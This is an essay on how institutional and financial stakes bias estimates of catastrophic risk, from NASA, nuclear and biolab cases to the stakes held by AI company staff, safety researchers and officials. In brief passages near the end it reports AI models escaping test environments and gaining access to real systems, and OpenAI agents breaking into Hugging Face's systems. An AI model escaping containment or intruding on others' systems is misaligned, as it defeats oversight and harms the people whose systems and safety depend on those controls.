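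The difference between these results and those for the lawyers and forensic experts is probably due in part to how ambiguous the evidence was. A grid of coloured squares leaves much less room for interpretation than 27 pages of testimony. In more realistic settings, Krizan and Windschitl did find a small effect on probabilities, of 0.20 standard deviations across five samples. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since there is also plenty of room for argument about where share prices will go next week.

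The participants also had different roles. People with a bet on the Dow Jones wanted a particular outcome, but they had no side to represent and no client to please. The law students had to build a case, and the advisers had to help someone who wanted a high or low price. These results suggest that belonging to a side biases judgment more reliably than wanting a particular outcome does. This isn't settled, because no experiment here varied the role and the bet separately on the same ambiguous question.

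### What carries over to AI risk

The evidence behind many AI risk estimates is ambiguous, more like a case file than a jar of beads, so it leaves room for bias. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people hold back from wishful judgments when they know that events could prove them wrong, but few AI risk estimates face that test. If an expert gives a 0.6% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack and no attack comes, the estimate could still be far too high, far too low or exactly right. Many nodes are also conditional on earlier steps that may never happen, so the estimates for them may never be tested. It isn't clear how much this lack of testing adds to bias, because the litigants and the advisers were biased even though they knew that someone would check their answers.

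Experience is unlikely to correct this bias. Babcock and colleagues argue that litigants would have to lose in court many times before they blamed their own judgment rather than unfair judges. Experts on AI catastrophes have no comparable record of outcomes to learn from.

The size of the bias is harder to apply to AI risk estimates. In Moore and colleagues' two experiments with advisers, the average private valuations differed from the professors' figure by 18% to 30%, which makes the 20% shifts in the five-node example look plausible. But the advisers gave one dollar value for a whole company. Nobody has shown that experts with a stake would shift every node in a chain by a similar amount, and a panel that has to explain each number might shift them less.

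The effect may also be larger in AI than in the laboratory. The experiments assigned people to sides they had no prior attachment to, usually for about an hour, while people who work on AI have often chosen their side and stayed on it for years. The extra time may not add much bias, however. Spamann's students were, if anything, more biased when they learned their role half an hour before the argument than when they had known it for five days, although those classes also differed in other ways.

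Prosecution and defence experts differed because of whom they thought they worked for, and the same could happen both to an AI company's staff and to researchers at a group that campaigns for a pause. If anything, the campaigner's job looks more like the law students' task, since it involves arguing for a conclusion in public. The direction of any bias among company staff is harder to predict. An engineer who wants to release a model has an obvious side, but a safety tester at the same company may see finding dangers as the whole point of the job. None of these experiments tested people whose professional role conflicts with their employer's interests.

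## When have institutional stakes skewed estimates of catastrophic risk?

Historical disputes about catastrophic risk involved far larger stakes and disagreements than the experiments with lawyers and auditors. As with the stock analysts, though, the estimates may have differed for reasons other than motive. In most of the six cases below, people who wanted to go ahead with a project gave a low estimate of its danger. In the dispute over Soviet missiles, the institution with the most to gain from a high estimate gave the highest one.

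### The Space Shuttle

Before the Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA managers, who had a programme to protect, put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the Shuttle was unpopular and often close to cancellation, and that NASA won support by exaggerating how often it would fly and how much it would save.

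Working engineers thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the accident commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets supported the engineers, since 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that those rockets carried no crew, and that with people aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

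NASA had set aside data on booster failures before. The Shuttle was due to launch a space probe containing plutonium, and the required safety study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. Jones reports that NASA chose to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, instead. Air Force reviewers complained that the study had disregarded its own data, "apparently per sponsor direction".

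Feynman also collected four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who estimated | Chance per mission |
| --- | --- |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, and their estimate was about 30 times lower than that of the NASA engineers at Marshall. The estimates rise as the estimator's stake in the engines falls, as would be expected if that stake biased them. But the highest estimate was not clearly the most accurate. No main-engine failure destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights, and if each flight had carried a 2% chance of one, the chance of such a record would have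 been about 7%.

NASA lost two Shuttles to other causes. A booster seal failed on Challenger, and in 2003 Columbia broke up on re-entry after insulating foam damaged its wing. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100.

Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper report on a NASA study that used 30 years of experience to estimate the risk in hindsight, putting it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely fell over those 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. These figures may be a little high,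 since they imply that the Shuttle had only about a 7% chance of surviving its first 24 flights, which it did.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' estimate. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to secure funding, or they may have sincerely believed the estimate, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued for an explanation closer to the second. As Jones summarises her work, the managers broke no rules. They had seen damaged seals on earlier flights that landed safely, and came to regard the damage as normal.

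Some of the danger was also hard to see in advance. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett estimate in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that a detailed risk assessment just before the Challenger flight would have shown about a fifth of the true risk. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have put it at 1 in 50. Missing knowledge can therefore explain why careful people were wrong by a factor of five or ten. It is a much weaker explanation for the estimate of 1 in 100,000, especially since a consultant working from failure data had estimated about 1 in 35 in 1983.

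### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. AI risk modellers take their method from the resulting 1975 study. Rasmussen worked part time, and AEC official Saul Levine ran the project day to day. About ten of the 60 people involved were AEC employees.

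The AEC both regulated and promoted nuclear power. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people, and opponents of nuclear power had quoted it ever since. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a history based partly on an AEC staff member's notebook, describes a general manager who hoped the Reactor Safety Study would bury the 1957 one. James Ramey, a commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, worried about what the new study might find and quipped, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." In the 1960s the AEC had already declined to publish an update of the 1957 study that made the consequences look worse.

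The commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected Rasmussen to confirm the accepted figure for a meltdown, about one in a million per reactor per year. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over when Congress broke up the AEC, instead gave 1 in 20,000, fifty times higher. The AEC had a strong interest in a low number, and it had paid for the study and helped to staff it, but the result was still unwelcome.

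The sponsor's interest is easier to see in the summary, the part most people read. Wellock traces it to a section comparing nuclear power with everyday dangers, which Ramey had added to the plan. The summary gave 100 reactors about the same chance of killing 1,000 people as a meteor, roughly once in a million years. The charts behind such comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. Cancers appearing years later were in a separate table, which showed 170 extra cases a year for a one-in-a-million accident. The summary also put the uncertainty in the probabilities at only a factor of five in either direction.

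No rival group produced an equally detailed estimate, but the NRC did appoint seven reviewers, including both critics and defenders of the study. The reviewers, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, said in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) that they could not tell whether the meltdown probability was too high or too low. The study had dealt poorly with faults that disable several safety systems at once, which would make its estimate too low. It had also relied on regulators' cautious assumptions and made no allowance for operators improvising in an emergency, which would make the estimate too high. The reviewers were certain that the stated range of uncertainty was much too narrow, and they called the summary a poor description of the study.

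The NRC then disowned the summary and, in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. The electricity industry's research institute had commissioned its own reviews, and Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* used them to argue that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so the critics and the industry agreed that the study was overconfident.

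Two months after the NRC's statement, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. By Lewis and colleagues' count, large commercial reactors in the United States had run for about 300 reactor-years by 1978. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 1.5%. One accident proves little about a rate, but this one makes it harder to believe that the study had overstated the danger twelvefold. The study had also correctly identified the kind of accident, a small coolant leak made worse by operators' mistakes.

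Ordinary overconfidence could explain the narrow range without any influence from the sponsor, especially since no commercial reactor had melted down and Rasmussen's team had no direct data.

An earlier dispute over reactors shows a commercial stake more plainly. If a reactor's emergency shutdown failed during an ordinary fault, such as a loss of feedwater, the core could melt, and preventing that might require costly design changes. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the chance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. AEC staff said 1 in 1,000, and according to Wellock, experts in three countries gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. An AEC adviser accused the company of using "fake probabilities".

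An honest modelling mistake could produce a number like General Electric's. Suppose a shutdown system has five backups, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 1,000 trillion. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all five share a manufacturing defect that disables them, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

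### The Kansas animal-disease laboratory

In the late 2000s the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned a high-security laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study diseases such as foot-and-mouth, a highly contagious infection of cattle and pigs. DHS and its contractors also assessed the risk that a disease would escape. They had an obvious interest in the result because Congress twice barred DHS from committing construction money until the National Research Council, an independent scientific adviser to the government, had reviewed the assessment (National Research Council, *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment*, 2012).

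The first assessment, in 2010, gave probabilities for separate ways a disease could escape but did not combine them. The reviewers combined them and reported, in the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, that DHS's own figures implied a nearly 70% chance of a foot-and-mouth disease outbreak over the laboratory's 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

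DHS reassessed the risk in 2012 and estimated it at 0.11% (Infection Control Today, *DHS Issues Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab*, 2012). The estimated yearly risk fell from about 1 in 42 to about 1 in 45,000. The 70% estimate covered only two scenarios and the new one covered 142 possible events, which alone should have raised the total.

The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* called the second assessment a substantial improvement because its methods were clearer and more conventional. But the reviewers thought some of its assumptions had made the risk look artificially low. They gave no estimate of their own, and Congress had not asked them for one in 2010 either, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (2010). The high and low estimates therefore both come from DHS's work, and nobody without a stake in the laboratory has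 published a third estimate.

The laboratory opened in 2023, so its record is still too short to test either figure. Even if the risk of an escape were 1 in 42 a year, the laboratory would have a 93% chance of operating for its first three years without one.

The estimate fell about a thousandfold after a high one had delayed the funding, which looks suspicious. But criticism is supposed to lead to safer designs and better analysis, and by 2012 DHS had a more detailed design to work from. The 70% may also have been too high, since the reviewers had accepted DHS's inputs only for the sake of the calculation. Too few comparable laboratories exist to tell from their records which assessment was more accurate.

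Kansas politicians and the local university, as well as DHS, had an interest in the project. Agri-Pulse's *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility* (2012) reported that the state's governor and both its senators reaffirmed their support on the day the critical 2012 review came out. The university posted a report, Kansas State University's *Qualitative Risk Analysis for NBAF*, that examined the risk to American livestock if the laboratory was not built, which is a fair question but also the one a supporter would choose to ask.

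### Engineered influenza

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier and his group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The risk of such work depends mainly on the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected and the chance that the infection then spreads widely.

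The virologist Ron Fouchier estimated in a 2015 *mBio* article that work like his would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. His own research programme depended on how risky such work was judged to be.

He was replying to the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, who had put the risk of a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that a laboratory did this work. They also had a stake, though a less direct one, because both had publicly opposed the experiments and their 2014 article argued for a moratorium. They estimated the chance of a laboratory infection at 0.2% a year, using US records that showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years. They put the chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic at 5% to 60%, based on models of how flu spreads. Multiplying the two gives roughly their total.

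The estimates differ mainly in the first step, the probability that a laboratory worker is infected. Fouchier argued that the average record of high-security laboratories did not apply to his, where staff were vaccinated and handled the virus inside sealed cabinets, so he lowered that probability. Disagreement about how flu spreads matters much less. Lipsitch and Inglesby's total varies only twelvefold across their range for the probability of spread, but their lowest total is more than three million times Fouchier's.

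Events have not settled the dispute. The US government paused funding for experiments of this kind in October 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. No known pandemic has come from the ferret work, but if the risk were 0.1% per laboratory per year, ten laboratories working for ten years would still have about a 90% chance of causing none.

Their professions may explain part of the gap. A virologist sees the precautions in his own laboratory every day, while an epidemiologist is used to working with records from many laboratories. Fouchier was surely right that his laboratory was safer than average. But nobody had measured how much safer, and multiplying a series of reductions is valid only if no single mistake defeats several precautions at once. In 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another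 laboratory, where precautions designed for H5N1 were of limited use because the staff didn't know they were handling it.

### The missile gap

Institutions can also gain from a high estimate. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and US intelligence agencies had to forecast how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would deploy. The armed services took part in the forecasts while competing for shares of the defense budget. The Air Force ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force was a good argument for buying more of both. A larger share for the Air Force would have meant a smaller one for the Army and Navy.

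In the National Intelligence Estimate of August 1960, the Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Army and Navy forecast 50, and the Central Intelligence Agency, which did not buy missiles, forecast 150.

By September 1961 the agencies had photographs from the first spy satellites, and they cut their joint estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50, although the Soviets probably had four.

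The ranking of the forecasts matches the services' budget interests well, but those interests explain only part of the error. The Air Force's forecast was four times the Army and Navy's, which was itself about twelve times too high. The CIA was almost as wrong as the Air Force. Something else must have raised all the forecasts, and there are several candidates. Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over the country stopped in May 1960 after the Soviets shot one down. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missiles he did not have. Analysts also based their forecasts on what Soviet factories could build, but the Soviets had decided not to build many of their clumsy first model.

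Caution probably contributed too, in which case some of the inflation was a safety margin that had found its way into the forecast.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start a new particle collider, journalists asked whether it might destroy the Earth. One fear was that collisions would create a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate. One of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the new collider, and all four belonged to a field whose researchers wanted its results.

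Busza and the others concluded that known physics firmly ruled out a catastrophe, and noted that cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that was building a larger collider, used a similar argument to put the risk below 2 in 100 million.

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, criticized this reasoning in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). The physicists had presented their limits as reassuring without asking how small a risk of killing everyone would have to be to be acceptable. Kent worked from those limits rather than a rival probability of disaster. Multiplying the CERN group's limit by the world's population of about six billion gives up to 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven group's most cautious limit gives up to 60,000. Kent calculated that the standards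 governments already applied to radiation would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year, even if the lives of future generations were ignored.

Brookhaven started its collider in 2000, CERN followed with its own, and neither caused a disaster. The physicists may well have been completely right. An upper limit on the risk based on cosmic rays depends partly on how much data there is, so the real risk could be far lower, or zero. Their main argument also rested on theory rather than on that limit. But the lack of a disaster is weak evidence that their reasoning was good, because a machine with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the world would almost certainly have run without one too, and no one would have survived to observe the alternative.

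The physicists may have found the limits reassuring because they were enthusiastic about the experiment, or because they were unfamiliar with risk analysis, since physicists seldom have to multiply a tiny probability by six billion lives.

### Which cases get remembered

These six cases are a poor sample for judging how often stakes distort estimates. People write histories and hold inquiries when something goes wrong, and few write about an interested party whose estimate was about right. Suppose that interested experts call a project safe 100 times and are badly wrong in 10 of them. If historians record 80% of the errors and 5% of the successes, readers will see eight errors and four or five successes. They would conclude that such experts are wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, when the real rate is 10%.

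By contrast, in a less familiar case described by Jones, a NASA analysis put the Apollo Moon programme's chance of success at less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the analysis. Apollo then landed astronauts on the Moon six times and lost nobody in space. The estimate was probably much too pessimistic, although fear of the risk also made the engineers more careful. NASA's stake affected how it handled the estimate, not the estimate itself. Jones blames the decision to stop the analysis for the later neglect of the Shuttle's dangers.

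Exaggerated risks are also harder to expose than understated ones. If a government cancels a laboratory because of an inflated estimate, nobody learns that it would have been safe. The missile gap was an exception because analysts could count the launchers in satellite images. Inflated estimates could therefore be common even though few of the famous examples involve them.

Project costs offer a less selective record, since every project eventually has a final cost. Benjamin and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 NASA missions which found that planners tended to underestimate costs whatever the size of the project. Adjusted for inflation, the Shuttle programme cost about 4.6 times its original estimate. NASA's inspector general listed a culture of optimism among the causes, along with technical complexity and unstable funding. Underestimating costs is different from underestimating catastrophic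 risk, but these findings at least suggest that optimism is common among people who want a project approved.

Rockets have a similar record. Across 19 launch systems, Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, say that risk models have usually underestimated those early failures because they describe the rocket as it will be after testing and experience have removed many of its faults. Modelers could make this error without any motive to underestimate risk, but the builders of new rockets do have such a motive, so the record cannot show how much the error and the motive each contribute.

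Stakes do not affect everyone in an institution equally. Feynman accused NASA's managers of exaggerating "to the point of fantasy", but he praised the people who checked the Shuttle's flight software. They had the same employer and the same launch schedule, yet he found no sign that they were fooling themselves.

### Where the numbers part

The gaps in these cases are much too large for the kind of bias measured in experiments to explain. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' study were off by less than a third on average, while the risk estimates of NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of 1,000. Even if an estimate were the product of nine probabilities, an expert would have to cut each one by more than half to lower the result by that factor.

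The larger gaps come from decisions about which past failures count. NASA's managers set aside the record of uncrewed rockets because the Shuttle carried people. Fouchier set aside much of the record of other laboratories because his had better precautions. General Electric's figure made sense only if backups never failed together. Each had some reason to think its own case was special, but no data showed how much that should lower the estimate, so a motive could easily influence the adjustment. The Air Force had similar freedom to estimate high, because nobody could count the missiles it said were hidden.

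In several cases, the institution with a stake in the estimate also controlled how it reached the public. The AEC withheld its 1960s update and presented the Rasmussen study through a reassuring summary. DHS published probabilities that together implied a 70% risk, but did not combine them. NASA stopped the Apollo analysis. None of this required an expert to change an estimate, so a reviewer who checked only the individual estimates for bias would have missed it.

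## What do people who estimate AI risk stand to gain or lose?

Almost everyone who knows enough to estimate AI risk has a stake in the answer. The table shows what the main groups could gain or lose, and which way their estimates would lean if those stakes biased them. The directions are guesses based on incentives, since hardly anyone has measured how such stakes affect estimates of AI risk.

| Group | Stake | Likely lean |
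| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' staff | Pay, shares, standing with colleagues | Low for their own company's models, though safety staff also gain if the danger looks serious |
| Company leaders | Large shareholdings, control, a lead over rivals | Low for a planned release, either way for AI in general |
| Academics with industry funding | Grants, computing power, future jobs | Low |
| Safety researchers on philanthropic grants | Grants, jobs, standing in the field | High |
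| Campaigners | Donations, influence, the success of the cause | High |
| Sceptics with a public position | Reputation, audience, sometimes investments | Low |
| Officials | Budgets, economic goals, blame | Low if they promote the industry, high if they guard against threats |
| Outside evaluators | Access to models, contracts, a name for finding problems | Low to keep access, high to prove their worth |

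The same person may be biased in different directions on different questions. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company could lose money if a high risk estimate holds back the company's next model, but probably loses nothing by telling a journalist that AI might be catastrophic some day. People arguing about who is biased often ignore this difference between the risk from one company's model and the risk from AI in general.

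### Shares and standing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares, an average of roughly $44 million each (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). Early employees own much of this. Cameron (2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 staff have more than $10 million, and 600 of them more than $100 million.

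Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Until then, at least 90% of each person's holding rises and falls with the share price. News that lowered the price by 10% would cost someone with the average holding $4.4 million on paper.

One expert's estimate for one node will almost never move a share price that far, so the direct financial reason to bias it is weaker than these sums suggest. But the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee, so loyalty might bias an employee's estimate even if the employee never thinks about their shares. Nobody has run that kind of experiment with stakes this large.

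Status inside the companies may bias estimates in the same direction. In September 2026, current and former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind recorded video testimonials for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports their complaint that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

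People who leave an AI company can still have a financial stake in it. One former OpenAI researcher, who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI shares he could not yet sell were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was worried about them. He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on their shares.

Anthropic's seven founders each own about $19.9 billion of stock and have pledged to give away 80% of it. The pledge limits what they can keep, but a higher share price still means more money for the causes they care about.

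### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI also used shares to keep former employees quiet. Willison (2024) quotes a Vox report that the company's exit papers banned people from ever criticising it or acknowledging the ban. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, estimated that he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

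Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Leaked documents soon cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, although that doesn't prove he had read the clause.

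OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the company had likewise promised not to criticize them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that a majority were released. But the next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk (covered in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*).

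Such agreements can distort what the public hears even if they change no one's beliefs. Suppose 100 people leave a company and 30 of them think its models are dangerous. If 20 of those 30 sign away the right to say so, outsiders can hear from 80 people, of whom 10 are worried. The worried share then appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%. Confidentiality also affects elicitation panels, because former employees may be free to give a probability but not the evidence behind it.

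Current employees can also lose their jobs. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were dismissed for being outspoken about safety.

### Grants, causes and access

People outside the AI companies usually receive less money, but their work may depend entirely on it. An academic may need a company's funding, computing power or access to its unreleased models. The Cochrane review of drug trials suggests that such dependence would make estimates more favourable to the sponsor, though a general research grant ties a researcher to the sponsor less closely than payment to test the sponsor's own product.

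Safety researchers are often funded by grants from philanthropists who give because they think AI could be catastrophic. A group founded to prevent a catastrophe would struggle to justify its budget if its own researchers estimated the risk at one in a million. Campaigners have the same problem with their donors, and arguing one side in public may also bias them.

Anthropic's stock market listing may give grant-funded researchers a financial interest in the company, because its founders have pledged donations that could exceed $100 billion. If even 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive over $1 billion. A researcher hoping for some of this money would have a reason to say that AI in general is dangerous, and perhaps to criticize Anthropic less. This is speculative, but a philanthropic grant doesn't guarantee independence from the industry.

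Officials have mixed incentives too. An administration that wants its companies to stay ahead of China has a reason to welcome low estimates. A security agency can use high estimates to argue for a bigger budget, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles. An official who expects to be blamed for a disaster, but not for a useful product arriving late, will also tend to overestimate the risk.

Evaluators need a company's permission to test a model before its release. They might lose that permission if they write a harsh report, but an evaluator who never finds a problem will have trouble attracting funders or staff.

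### The charge that companies play risk down

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that a company under voluntary oversight "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Its main example is OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. It kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman admitted that the company had been slower than it would have liked. Koch and his co-authors, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, help whistleblowers at AI companies, so they also have a position to defend.

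If companies play down risk to keep building, we would expect them to disclose bad news late and to estimate lower risk than outsiders with the same evidence. The slow disclosures are consistent with this, although lawyers or confusion could also cause delays. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) relays Axios interviews with at least 24 sources at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whom described executives as out of touch with how large the risks are.

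It is harder to explain why senior people volunteer alarming statements. Before the flotation, Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because companies list nearly every danger in a prospectus so that investors can't sue over an omission. But legal caution doesn't explain why Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%.

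Even a company that is frank about AI in general could underestimate the risk from the model it is about to sell.

### The charge that companies play risk up

Other critics think the warnings are a form of advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction also promotes the technology as extraordinarily powerful. Richard Seymour makes this case from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). On this view, insiders who warn that their products could end humanity are claiming that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment, and the fantasy distracts people from the damage AI already does. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise calls the extinction threat a story that the industry has imposed.

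A related accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks is also a venture capitalist (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*), so he may have had his own reasons to oppose those laws. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration on many things.

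In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers all these stories clearly false. He argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

The second argument is a strong reply to the claim that the leaders invented the danger to sell a product, but it doesn't show that they would repeat their warnings so often if the warnings lost them customers. The third depends on how customers and investors react. Anthropic's $81 billion flotation suggests that warnings of extinction don't frighten many investors away, though whether they attracted any is unknown.

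The timing of the warnings doesn't settle the dispute either. They grew louder in September 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which fits the theory that they are advertising. But sincere people would also have been more worried by then. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that both companies had announced a few weeks earlier that their models had escaped from test environments and gained access to real computer systems.

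If the capture theory is right, Anthropic should favour rules that burden smaller rivals most. But it endorsed California's SB 53, which mostly spares start-ups. However, it also wants a legal way for competing developers to coordinate on releasing powerful models. A small competitor might call that a cartel, though it might seem the obvious solution to someone worried about a race between developers.

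Under the advertising theory, a company that used danger to sell its product would want a high estimate of what its AI model can do and a low estimate of the chance that criminals get past its safeguards. Its total risk estimate might then look ordinary. A reviewer could check for this pattern by comparing the company's estimates with outsiders' at each node of the risk model.

### The charge that safety researchers inflate risk

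Critics of the safety field argue that its members exaggerate the danger because their jobs, grants and status depend on it being real. If this were the main reason for their high estimates, people who did not need the grants should give lower estimates, and researchers should lower theirs after leaving the field.

Money alone is a weak explanation for high estimates of AI risk. Many safety researchers have skills that AI companies pay for, and could have earned shares worth millions at Anthropic. Some well-paid company employees also give high estimates. The financial explanation is stronger for organisations, which can't easily change their purpose. Status is also a stronger explanation, because in a small field where most people think the risk is serious, a researcher who concludes that it is negligible may lose friends and invitations as well as a grant.

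Selection could produce the same pattern even if nobody exaggerates, because people who think the risk is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it. Selection may also leave forecasting with less worried people, since a forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is very dangerous might quit to work on safety.

The argument from incentives can also be used against either side, since a critic can as easily say that developers need the risk to be low as that safety researchers need it to be high.

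### Insiders who give high estimates

Some insiders say things that seem to go against their interests. In one of the Palisade videos, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high". Hubinger gave his own estimate in reply to a colleague's resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

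That colleague was Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares there would have vested after six. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

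These statements are good evidence that the speakers are sincere. Coxon had little apparent reason to give up his shares to advertise a company he was leaving. He was also more measured than someone trying to cause a sensation would need to be. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon called Anthropic by far the more responsible of his two employers and did not think it was currently cutting corners on safety, but feared that competition would eventually force it to.

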